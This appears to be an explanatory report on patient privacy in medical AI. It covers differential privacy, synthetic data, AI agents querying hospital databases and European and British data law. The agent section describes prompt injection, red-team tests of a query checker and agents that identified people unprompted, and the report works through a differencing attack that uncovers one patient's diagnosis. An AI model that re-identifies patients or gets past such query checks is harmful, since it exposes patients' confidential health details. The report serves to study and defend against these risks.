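In ordinary training, a program calculates how each record would change the model's numbers. In private training, the program limits each record's effect by shrinking any change above a fixed size, a step called clipping. It then sums the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the size limit, and updates the model. Each repetition uses up part of the privacy budget.

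The noise makes the model less accurate, but how much less depends heavily on what the model had learned beforehand. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models to recognise findings such as pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 591,884 X-rays from five datasets, and these are the average AUROC scores:

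| What the model had learned from before | No differential privacy | ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |

A model already trained on other chest X-rays has less to learn from the private data, so the noise reduces its performance less. But those other X-rays also came from patients, and the best result under privacy does not protect them. The last row of the table is therefore the fairer measure of how much performance is lost when everyone is protected.

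Performance drops most on small datasets. On the smallest, with 12,000 training images, the score of the model first trained on ordinary photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594, not far above guessing. On two of the datasets, training only a small set of numbers added to the best model roughly halved its performance loss, because less noise was added overall.

Performance losses on health records vary just as widely. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues summarise, a model for tables of patient data scored 0.98 without privacy protection, 0.92 with an ε of 10 and 0.70 with an ε of 1. The review found that performance usually stayed close to normal when ε was between 5 and 10. However, the formal privacy guarantee is weak at those settings, so hospitals have to weigh accuracy against privacy.

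### Small groups of patients

An average can hide a larger loss for some patients. A model often makes bigger errors on patients who are unlike most others, so training on their records would change its parameters more. Clipping reduces those changes the most, and noise can obscure what is left.

In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, patients aged 70 or over usually got the least accurate results. For the best model, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was already 0.039 without privacy protections, and the strictest privacy setting widened it slightly to 0.044.

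Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, tried to reduce such gaps by replacing the fixed size limit with one that adapts during training and takes effect gradually. They tested the method on intensive care records, hospital notes and a non-medical dataset about income, with an ε of 8. Compared with standard private training, the method reduced differences in prediction error between groups by up to 87%.

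The result is encouraging, but their explanation, that a gradual limit preserves the differences between large changes, is doubtful. Under their formula, with a limit of 1, changes of size 20 and 1,000 both shrink to almost exactly 1. Gradual clipping without the adaptive limit also failed to reduce the gaps consistently.

### Protecting a record or protecting a patient

Many studies protect each record separately, but a patient may have several. Suppose Joan has five X-rays in a dataset and the hospital protects each one with an ε of 1. For all five together, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 5, and an attacker could be up to 99.3% certain, rather than 73%. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers each X-ray, not each patient.

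Memorisation can affect patients' care as well as their confidentiality. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. When patients returned with a new illness, these models were more likely to miss it than models that hadn't been trained on those patients' records, because the predictions shifted towards the patients' earlier health. Most of these shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. The team simulated the diagnoses, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in hospitals.

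They then tried differential privacy on models that read heart traces. When they protected each record with an ε of 1, many predictions still shifted. When they protected each patient instead, with the same ε, they found no significant shifts in predictions on later records. Accuracy fell, partly because their simple method kept only one trace per patient. A hospital should therefore ask a developer whether the protection covers each record or each patient, as well as the value of ε.

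Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a hospital releases two models trained on Joan's record, each with an ε of 1, the combined ε can be 2, and the attacker's limit rises to 88%. Rahimian and colleagues propose ledgers that record how much of the privacy budget each use consumes. Such a ledger would have to cover every institution that holds a copy of her record, which would be difficult to organise.

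### Why artificial does not mean anonymous

To make synthetic data, a developer trains a model on real records and then uses it to generate new ones. A health record model can generate a whole history from the start, the same way it predicts a patient's future. In another common design, one program generates records while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. The developer then shares the generated records instead of the real ones.

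Synthetic data can still expose real patients. A generator that has memorised Joan's history can reproduce it, including her six days in hospital and her alcohol dependence, and her neighbour would learn as much from that record as from the original. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they list as an advantage of synthetic data that it eliminates the risk of re-identification because nobody shares real patient data.

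A good generator will produce routine histories that resemble those of many patients, so a close match to a real record doesn't prove a leak. As with other models, a membership inference test needs held-out patients for comparison. If the synthetic records are consistently closer to the patients in the training data than to the held-out patients, the generator has leaked information about who was in that data.

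In *Membership inference attacks against synthetic health data*, Zhang, Yan and Malin (2022) found that their attack worked very well on partly synthetic data, in which some values in each record are still real. Fully synthetic data was only slightly vulnerable and in most cases seemed well enough protected. This supports sharing fully synthetic data in many cases, but as with other memorisation audits, a low average risk can hide a few exposed patients.

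A developer can get a firmer guarantee by training the generator with differential privacy. The guarantee covers any number of records the generator produces, but performance can drop sharply. In one study of generated health records that Mohammadi and colleagues include, the AUROC fell from 0.80 without privacy to 0.68 with an ε of 10 and 0.66 with an ε of 1. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites earlier work in which private synthetic data kept its overall accuracy but often gave less fair results for minority groups.

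Some organisations use differential privacy. It has not been used on a large scale in healthcare, though Rahimian and colleagues mention Israel's release of data from its national birth registry as a possible exception.

Synthetic records are useful for teaching, and for writing software before a researcher gets access to real data. They are less suitable for a final test of a medical model. If the generator has missed a rare complication, the synthetic patients won't have it, and the test can't show whether the model would recognise it.

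### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption normally protects records only while a computer stores or sends them, because the computer must decrypt them to use them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, so a cloud company could process Joan's record without being able to read it. In secure multiparty computation, several hospitals calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

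Both methods give strong protection but need a lot of extra computing or communication. Yang and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for many complex machine learning tasks. Rahimian and colleagues add that many organisations lack the equipment and skills for such methods, although newer systems have made some analyses across several hospitals feasible. Encryption also doesn't make the result safe to publish. Once decrypted, a model that has memorised Joan's record poses the same risk as one trained in the ordinary way that has memorised it.

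### Which risks remain

These techniques protect against different people, so a project may need several of them:

| Technique | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Theft or misuse of one central store of records | Updates or the finished model may leak; a hospital may sabotage the training |
| Federated evaluation | A developer seeing the test patients' records | Repeated scores may leak; a hospital may report false ones |
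| Differential privacy | Anyone learning much about one person from a result | ε may be too large, or the guarantee may cover only single records |
| Synthetic data | Recipients handling the original records | The generator may copy patients or miss rare illnesses |
| Encrypted computation | The operator of the computer reading the records | The decrypted result may leak |

An untrustworthy hospital is a problem for all of these methods. It has its own patients' records in readable form and can misuse them outside the shared project. In federated learning, it also receives the shared model in every round and can search it for traces of other hospitals' patients. It could also send harmful updates, which secure aggregation makes harder to detect because the server can't inspect any one hospital's contribution.

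None of these techniques can make a project's purpose acceptable, either. Suppose Joan's hospital tells patients that their records will help to improve heart care, then joins a federated project that helps an insurer set its prices. Even if the hospitals encrypted every update and used a very small ε, so that nobody outside learned anything about her drinking, her hospital would still have misled her about why it was using what she told her doctor.

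## What changes when AI services and agents handle patient records?

When researchers use an online AI service, they may give the company that runs it access to patients' records. When an AI agent queries the database for them, fewer people need to see the records. But an agent can also run so many queries that results which seem harmless individually together reveal a single patient's diagnosis. Data holders have written rules about online services, but those rules barely cover agents.

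### Pasting records into a chatbot

Suppose a researcher has permission to use Joan Pickett's de-identified discharge letter, pastes it into an online chatbot and asks for a list of her illnesses. The company that runs the chatbot now has a copy of the letter on its computers. The same thing happens when a researcher sends 10,000 letters through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, to test how well a language model reads hospital notes. The hospital agreed to share the letters with the researcher, but the company has signed no agreement covering them.

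Hospitals already keep records on rented cloud computers, so involving another company isn't wrong in itself. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the company has promised. If it keeps the letters, a hacker could steal them later. If it trains its next model on them, that model may memorise them and reproduce them for a stranger. If it lets employees read what users send, as some companies do to look for misuse, people the hospital has never vetted could see what Joan told her doctor.

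Researchers who get MIMIC-IV from the online archive PhysioNet promise not to share access to it with anyone else. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) applied that promise to chatbots. It ruled out sending the data to companies such as OpenAI, but suggested four services researchers could use, including Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models. Researchers who chose Microsoft had to opt out of human review, because their agreement with PhysioNet did not allow them to let Microsoft check the data for abuse.

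PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) is stricter and names no acceptable services. It strongly recommends that researchers run language models on their own computers. Those who use an outside service must verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may hold copies in its logs or temporary storage, and tells researchers to avoid any service they can't fully verify.

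The policy is awkward because it repeats the ban on sending data through APIs and then sets conditions for doing so. Presumably PhysioNet regards a service that meets the conditions as part of the researcher's own equipment. But hardly any researcher can inspect a company's logs, so the last condition, taken strictly, would exclude almost every service. PhysioNet has announced no revision since then in its news items up to *WFDB Python package version 5.0.0* (2026), posted on 21 November.

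The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has a similar rule for genomes and related records that researchers must apply to use. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids researchers from entering this data into public AI tools. It is less clear about services that a university uses under a private contract. NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* page warns that sending research data to any AI provider outside NIH could disclose it, which suggests caution with those services too.

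### Rules for trained models

The same NIH notice covers models that researchers train on the data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) and UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* also cover them, but the three sets of rules differ:

| Data holder | What researchers may do with a trained model |
|---|---|
| PhysioNet, for MIMIC | Share it on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records |
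| NIH | Share a generative model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and delete it when the project closes |
| UK Biobank | Share it with others, unless it could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones, real or synthetic |

NIH has called its restrictions a temporary pause, introduced because models may memorise and leak data. NIH (2025) then proposed changes to its wider policy on genomic data and took comments until March 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) followed in April but did not replace the notice on AI. NIH doesn't appear to have issued the promised guidance, so the pause has lasted more than 20 months.

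UK Biobank's rule fits the evidence best because it depends on what a model can reveal, which varies greatly between models. But researchers must judge this themselves, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model won't reveal patient data. Read literally, the rule also stops researchers from sharing any health record model that generates whole patient histories, even if it has memorised no patient's record.

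The British campaign group medConfidential would go further than all three. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model inside the secure environment and take out only the knowledge they gain. That works for a finding that fits in a sentence, such as "this drug helps these patients", but it would be hard to do with a model that estimates the risk of 1,000 diseases from a patient's whole history.

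### How an agent answers a question

An agent follows much the same steps as a human analyst. If a researcher asks how many women with heart failure are also dependent on alcohol, the agent looks up which tables contain diagnoses and which codes stand for the two conditions. It then writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and runs it. If the database returns an error or an implausible count of zero, the agent rewrites the query and tries again. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes an earlier system, EHRAgent, that writes and debugs code to answer questions across several tables.

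*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) puts safeguards around such agents. The system works on records in OMOP, a common format that hospitals in many countries use. One agent plans the work and writes the answer, another translates medical terms into codes, and another writes the SQL. The SQL agent can only look up how the database is organised and run queries that read from approved tables.

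Agents sometimes make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them by hiding instructions in text that the agents read, which is known as prompt injection. FastOMOP therefore uses a separate program to check every query against fixed rules before it reaches the database. Nothing that the agents write can change those rules, but each hospital can adjust them, for example to restrict columns that contain personal details. The system also records every step between the question and the answer. By default, the language model runs on local computers, so the records can stay there too.

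The team tested FastOMOP on 2,047 questions made from 56 templates, such as how many patients took one drug and later another. It correctly answered 94% of questions about 27 artificial patients, 84% about MIMIC-IV, and 86.5% about a database of more than 2 million patients in Lancashire, England. Accuracy fell to 40% on questions involving three or more medical concepts.

A researcher who never reads the query may publish a wrong count, because it looks just like a right one. Real questions are probably messier than these, and the team had refined the agents' instructions using one question from each template. But the two language models they used, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are now far behind the best models, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

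The team also gave the system 20 unsafe requests, such as to list every patient's name and date of birth, delete a table or copy results to an outside file. The checking program blocked all 20. The system also turned down 20 irrelevant questions, including one about the weather in London.

These results show that the checks work, but they don't show how often the checks would fail. A checker that missed one attack in ten would still block all 20 attacks about 12% of the time. Several of the attacks would have damaged the database without exposing patient data, and each attack involved only one forbidden action. Moeller-Grell and colleagues acknowledge that 20 attacks are too few and call for tests of multi-step attacks.

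### From a question to a draft paper

In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) present CARIS, a system that automates most of a study. A doctor describes a topic and answers the system's questions. CARIS then searches the medical literature, drafts the application for ethical approval, extracts the patients' data, trains several prediction models and writes a paper.

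They tried it on MIMIC-IV, on surgical records from a hospital in Seoul and on synthetic data. The plan and ethics documents took about two hours, training took between five minutes and ten hours, and the paper took five to ten minutes. On MIMIC-IV, the best model for predicting which patients would return to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.715, similar to those of models researchers built by hand.

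Experts still had to correct the ethics documents over three or four rounds, often because the system had defined the patients or the outcome badly. When Claude Sonnet graded the finished papers against a reporting checklist, it found 96% of the required items, but a human grader found only 82%. The AI grader also rated originality too highly and often missed errors in figures. A hospital that uses one AI system to check another's work will probably miss some problems.

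Kim and colleagues call the system privacy-preserving because its users see only the outputs and can't open the database. But in their tests the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 through an API, and its tools can run SQL queries and read files. Unless the tools filter what they return, patients' rows could go to the company that runs the model. Joan's record would then be less visible to the researcher than before but more visible to an AI company. FastOMOP avoids this when its model runs locally. When its team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead, the model received whatever the queries returned, although for questions like these that should mostly have been counts.

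*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes keeping outside AI systems away from sensitive data altogether. An outside agent would plan a study and agree on a narrow task with the hospital. The hospital's own certified agent, or a human expert, would then do the task on the hospital's network. The hospital would still have to check what it sent back to the outside agent.

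### What hospitals gain and what they risk

If an agent does the analysis, no analyst has to read through patient records, so nobody can come across a neighbour's illness by chance. The hospital can also log every query in full. Because the agent's work is code, two hospitals that use OMOP could run the same query on their own computers and exchange only the totals.

But the record of queries is also a risk. If an agent reads Joan's discharge letter and the system logs every step, the log will contain her letter. Hospital staff may guard the log less carefully than the database, or not know that it holds patients' details. Some agent software also sends data about its use to outside companies. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) switched this feature off when they had agents process exam reports about a Brazilian breast specialist's patients.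 A hospital should check whether its software has this feature before an agent touches any records, and protect the logs as strictly as the records themselves.

An agent with web access might also link a record to a news story or social media post within minutes. In earlier experiments, agents identified people by name during an ordinary analysis without being asked. Cutting off web access removes most of this danger, but the agent can still link any datasets the hospital has given it.

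Agents also produce results faster than people can inspect them. Suppose an agent tries many versions of a study overnight and asks to export 500 tables. At ten minutes per table, one person would need 83 hours to check them all, or about two working weeks. The hospital could limit how many tables each project may export, which would push researchers to decide which ones they need.

### Two safe counts that expose one patient

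Checking each result separately isn't enough, because two safe results can be unsafe together. Suppose a hospital lets an agent answer any question with a count, as long as the count is at least ten. Joan's neighbour knows that she was 67 and spent six days there in 2021 with heart failure. He gets access to the agent and asks for four counts:

| Women admitted with heart failure in 2021 | Everyone | Leaving out anyone aged 67 who stayed six days | Difference |
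|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 212 | 211 | 1 |
| Those dependent on alcohol | 31 | 30 | 1 |

He learns from the top row that exactly one patient fits Joan's description, and from the bottom row that this patient is dependent on alcohol. He can work this out even though every count is well above ten and no query returned a row about an individual. Computer scientists call this a differencing attack.

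An agent could do the same thing by accident. Researchers often adjust which patients a study includes, for example by raising the minimum age or leaving out very short stays, and an agent may try hundreds of such changes. Whenever a change removes only one patient, the difference between the old and new counts describes that person.

Rounding helps, but an agent can get around it. If the hospital rounds to the nearest five, 31 and 30 both become 30, and the neighbour learns nothing. But 33 and 32 become 35 and 30. He can add another group of patients, such as men over 80, to both queries and keep changing the group until the two counts round differently. If Joan is in only one of the two counts, about one pair in five will round differently.

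The checking program could also compare each query with earlier ones and refuse it if their patient groups differ by only a few people. A thousand queries form about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. But an attacker can spread the subtraction over three, four or more queries, and there are far too many of those combinations to check.

Differential privacy limits what any combination of answers can reveal about a patient, but it makes the answers much less accurate when an agent asks many questions. If the hospital divides a total ε of 1 equally among 1,000 counts, the standard method adds noise that changes each count by about 1,000 patients on average. Better accounting can reduce the noise severalfold, but it would still be much larger than a count of 31.

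A more practical arrangement keeps both the agent and its language model inside the secure environment, where the agent can use exact counts, and limits what leaves. An agent may need 1,000 counts to plan a study, but the published paper may need only 20. Spreading the same ε over 20 counts brings the average change to each count down to about 20 patients, which is tolerable for large groups. The neighbour couldn't question the agent from outside, and the output check would have far fewer numbers to compare.

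### Who answers for a query that nobody read?

Under current contracts, the researcher who signed for the data is usually responsible for it, along with their institution. PhysioNet makes researchers responsible for how they use language models, and UK Biobank legally obliges them to ensure that any public AI tool they use complies with its rules. All of Us, an American research programme, makes users fully responsible for any software they bring onto its platform, according to its *Policy Questions* page. NIH's 2026 terms for people who build software for its data collections hold the lead developer and the institution responsible for all uses of the data.

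Holding researchers responsible for what their agents do is a sensible starting point. The researcher decides which agent to use, what to ask it and what it may access. An agent can't sign a contract, pay a fine or lose a career, and a researcher who could blame the software would have little reason to choose it carefully.

A contract that names who is responsible protects patients only if somebody notices when something goes wrong. NIH's terms require developers to report a leak within 24 hours of identifying it. If an agent leaks data while running 1,000 queries overnight and nobody reads the log, the 24-hour reporting period may never begin.

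It can also be hard to tell whether a researcher or an agent did something. In November 2026, PhysioNet released a tool that lets researchers create an access token, a kind of password for programs, so that scheduled jobs can download data through their accounts. An agent with such a token could download restricted records under the researcher's name while the researcher was away. The UK Biobank leaks showed how much trouble a borrowed login can cause. Data holders could give each agent its own account, tied to a named person, so that anyone reading the logs can tell which queries came from software.

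Researchers also shouldn't carry all the responsibility, because they can't see everything that matters. If one team publishes a count of 31 and another publishes 30, neither may know about the other, and only the data holder can spot the problem. medConfidential would make the secure environment, the project's leaders and the data controllers responsible for checking that researchers follow the rules. For agents, this could mean the data holder checks released results against one another, while a named member of the research team limits the number of queries, reads a sample of them and can stop the agent.

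## What do European and British law require?

European and British law let a hospital share patients' records for AI research without asking each patient first, if it has another legal ground and protects the data. Data-protection law stops applying once the data is anonymous, but judges, regulators and governments disagree about when data counts as anonymous. British hospitals also owe patients a duty of confidentiality under separate law that judges developed case by case.

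### Two permissions for each use

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the European Union since May 2018. Britain kept a copy when it left and has since amended it. Under either version, anyone who uses personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is one, but a public university can rely instead on a task it carries out in the public interest, and a company can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the person the data describes outweigh them.

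Health and genetic data need a second permission. Article 9 forbids their use unless one of ten conditions applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research. These are typical combinations for a record like Joan Pickett's:

| Who uses the record, and why | Lawful basis (Article 6) | Condition for health data (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Her hospital, to treat her | Public task | Medical care |
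| A university, to train a model | Public task | Scientific research |
| A company, to train a model | Legitimate interests | Scientific research |
| A study that relies on volunteers' agreement | Consent | Explicit consent |

The research condition requires a European or national law that allows the research and protects patients, so the rules differ between countries. Irish regulations make explicit consent the normal safeguard in health research, though a committee can waive it. Under a 2019 Finnish law, a state agency called Findata gives researchers permits to use health records without patients' consent.

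Consent is an awkward legal basis for hospital research. It is valid under the GDPR only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it at any time. Joan, breathless in an emergency department, may not feel free to refuse the people treating her. If she later withdraws, a team that relied on her consent loses its legal basis for using her record. Researchers therefore often ask patients to sign a consent form for ethical reasons, or to satisfy the duty of confidentiality, while relying on the public interest as their legal basis under the GDPR. A patient who signs could easily think that the whole project depends on her signature.

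In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on research. Under these guidelines, developers can train AI models on personal data without individual consent if they have another sufficient legal basis, according to apd.cat's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research*. Researchers who rely on consent can combine broad consent with separate consent requests for particular projects as these take shape, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

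### What researchers are excused from

An organisation that collects data for one purpose normally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible, so a hospital that recorded a patient's blood results for treatment can later use them in a study. Researchers may also keep data for longer than others could. Those who got the data from a hospital rather than from the patients needn't contact each patient if that would take disproportionate effort. National law can also limit some of the patients' rights, such as the right to see their data.

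In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should use only the data they need, replace names with codes if the study still works that way, and use anonymous data if that is enough. Before starting a large project with health data, the data controller must also assess the risks in writing.

The GDPR does not specify how many records are too many, but a regulator can ask a team training a health record model for evidence that more records make the model better. The three health systems in Burkhart and colleagues' experiment gained little from pooling their records. A hospital network with similarly small gains would find it hard to show that it needed to pool everything.

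### Anonymous to whom?

If Joan's hospital sends her pseudonymised record to a university, the record is still personal data for the hospital, which has the key. Whether it is also personal data for the university was disputed until September 2025, when the EU's highest court decided a case about a failed bank.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) is better known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

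The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no realistic way of identifying the people in the data, the data may be anonymous to that recipient. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach because whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

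But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. The court reasoned that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the organisation itself can identify the people at that point. The case was about the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A hospital that collects information from patients and intends to share it should therefore tell them which organisations, or what kinds of organisation, will receive it, even if the recipients will never be able to tell whose records they have.

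The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board published for consultation in July, applies the ruling to hospitals. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an institute that decides for itself what to study. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If the hospital instead hired a company to analyse the records on its instructions, they would be personal data for the company too, because the hospital can identify the patients and could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing.

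A recipient can treat data as anonymous only if the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice. Under the draft, the recipient has to consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use, including methods that need another person's help, but can leave out any that would take disproportionate time, money and work. It may also have to consider neighbours, dishonest employees and criminals who could get the data.

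The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to re-identify patients, which weakens Seastedt and colleagues' argument that criminals have better targets. If even one patient in a dataset remains identifiable, the recipient must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the anonymous and personal parts separately.

The EDPB accepts that a ban in legislation can make a method of re-identification unlikely enough to ignore, unless there is evidence that people would break the ban. It does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification the same way, and would count the contract only as a supplement to technical protection. The agreement that researchers sign to use MIMIC-IV would therefore not be enough to make those records anonymous in Europe.

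Data can also stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it. A method of identifying people that once took disproportionate effort may take little effort with AI agents, so the EDPB advises organisations to reassess the risk periodically. A university that lawfully treats a set of hospital records as anonymous today could in a few years be holding personal data and need a lawful basis for keeping it.

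### When a model counts as anonymous

A model trained on patients' records may itself be personal data. If it is, everyone who stores or uses it has to comply with the GDPR, but if it is anonymous, a developer can publish it without a lawful basis.

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB when an AI model counts as anonymous, and the board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer has to establish that there is only an insignificant chance of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model, or obtaining it through prompts, even by accident. As with records, the developer has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

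The board expects evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks and documents showing how the developer chose the data and limited memorisation. It doesn't set a pass mark. The language model that reproduced names from Yale's patient records would clearly fail. Stibbe and colleagues' health record model is a harder case, because it retained only faint traces of individual patients.

An average score near chance is probably not enough to show that a model is anonymous. The draft guidelines of 2026 require the risk to be insignificant for every person in a dataset, and there seems to be little reason to treat a model more leniently. If a realistic attacker could single out even the few highly exposed patients that Knolle and colleagues found, the whole model would be personal data.

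Opinion 28/2024 also covers a hospital that buys a model from a developer who trained it unlawfully. If the model contains personal data, the hospital should check how the developer made it before using it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, although the developer may still face penalties for the training. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to call their models anonymous, and regulators have good reason to insist on seeing the tests behind that claim. The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's extra conditions for health data.

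### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, one change would redefine personal data so that pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means of re-identifying the person.

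The Commission's proposal resembled the ruling in EDPS v SRB but went further. Suppose an institute cannot identify anyone from the hospital records it receives, but may pass them on to an insurer that can. Under the court's rulings, as the EDPB reads them, the records are personal data for the insurer and indirectly for the institute. Under the Commission's wording, they would not become personal data for the institute merely because the insurer could identify people.

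The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that an overly broad definition of personal data doesn't protect people better and diverts effort from the risks that matter to them. It wants the GDPR itself to state that identifiability depends on context. This would help small research groups, which now have to work out their position from a series of court judgments.

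The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change because it was out of line with the court's rulings and would greatly narrow the concept of personal data. IAPP reported that they also thought a definition should "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". The Commission had wanted the power to decide later, by a technical measure, when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The regulators objected that such a decision directly affects what the law covers (Privacy Laws & Business, *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*). This objection seems the strongest, because elected lawmakers should make a choice that could take millions of health records outside the GDPR.

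The regulators have largely won so far. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the proposed new definition of personal data from its first draft. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the Council had also dropped a proposed definition of scientific research. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France and Poland supported keeping the existing definition of personal data, though Poland was open to another solution. A Council working paper suggested adding an article to explain when a person is identifiable, with the EDPB giving an opinion on pseudonymisation.

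EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the current definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their text would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the changes create "massive loopholes for AI". Because hospitals and universities can already use the research condition, the changes may affect them less than technology companies.

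The European Parliament also has to agree its position before the final negotiations can start. Its talks have paused because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. In December 2026, the definition of personal data is therefore still the one that has applied since 2018, as the court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB. The part of the package about the EU's AI Act moved faster, and the law firm Legance (2026) reported a provisional deal on it in May.

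### One project in the European Health Data Space

The GDPR allows hospitals to share records for research but seldom obliges them to. A hospital can refuse because its lawyers are nervous or its staff are busy. The European Health Data Space, which the EU created in 2025 by Regulation 2025/327, will make sharing compulsory once a public authority has approved a project. Its rules on secondary use start to apply in stages:

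| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2029 | Access to most kinds of data, including hospital records, insurance claims and disease registries |
| 26 March 2031 | Access to genomes, clinical trials and research cohorts, among others |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the system |

Suppose that in April 2029, a company in Antwerp with 30 employees wants to train a model to predict which patients with heart failure will soon be back in hospital. It starts by searching a public catalogue in which data holders must describe their datasets. These holders include hospitals, health insurers, disease registries, and makers of medical devices and wellness apps. Individual researchers are generally exempt, as are firms with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover.

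The company then applies to Belgium's health data access body, the public authority that decides on applications there. It has to name a permitted purpose. One is health research, which under the regulation expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Companies can apply on the same terms as universities, provided the work is meant to benefit patients, health workers or the health system.

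The access body gives out anonymous data by default, so the company explains that it needs whole patient histories and asks for pseudonymised records. It must then show a lawful basis under the GDPR, probably its legitimate interests. It also describes its security measures and explains why it needs each type of data. Some countries will also require an ethics review.

The access body has three months to decide. If it grants a permit, the hospitals have up to three months to supply the records of patients who have not opted out. The access body then has two months to prepare the data. The company could therefore start work about eight months after it applied, or 14 months if the access body and the hospitals use the extensions that the regulation normally allows. That is slow for a company that releases a new model every few months, but it may still be faster than negotiating with 20 hospitals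 one by one.

The company's staff log in to a secure data environment to use the records, so the records never reach Antwerp. The environment tracks what staff do, and they can take out only non-personal data. The access body must carry out the kind of output check that UK Biobank lacked.

When the company wants to take its trained model out of the environment, the access body will presumably have to decide whether the model is anonymous, using tests like those in Opinion 28/2024. The regulation doesn't set a standard for this decision, and the access body will need staff who can run the attacks used in such tests. If the model fails, the company might have to leave it in the environment or retrain it with stronger protection.

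The company may not try to re-identify anyone. This ban is in legislation, not just a contract, so it should carry more weight in the EDPB's test of what is reasonably likely. The regulation also forbids using the data to advertise, make decisions that harm people, set insurance premiums or decide on job offers. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

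An insurer might later offer to buy the finished model to set its prices. The regulation bars the company from using the patients' records for that purpose. It is less clear whether the ban also covers an anonymous model used by an insurer that never held a permit, because the regulation restricts what people do with the data. An access body could reduce the uncertainty by asking applicants who will use the model and writing the answer into the permit.

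The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and the access body deletes the records from the environment within six months after the permit expires. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. Nobody can apply for one until 2029, so for now researchers in the EU depend on national systems such as Finland's, or on each hospital's willingness to share.

### The duty that British law adds

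In Britain, a hospital must follow the common law, which comes from judges' decisions, as well as the GDPR. Joan told her doctor about her drinking in confidence, so the common law obliges the hospital to keep it confidential. This duty continues after a patient's death, whereas data-protection law covers only the living. The difference matters because many records in a large training set belong to people who have died.

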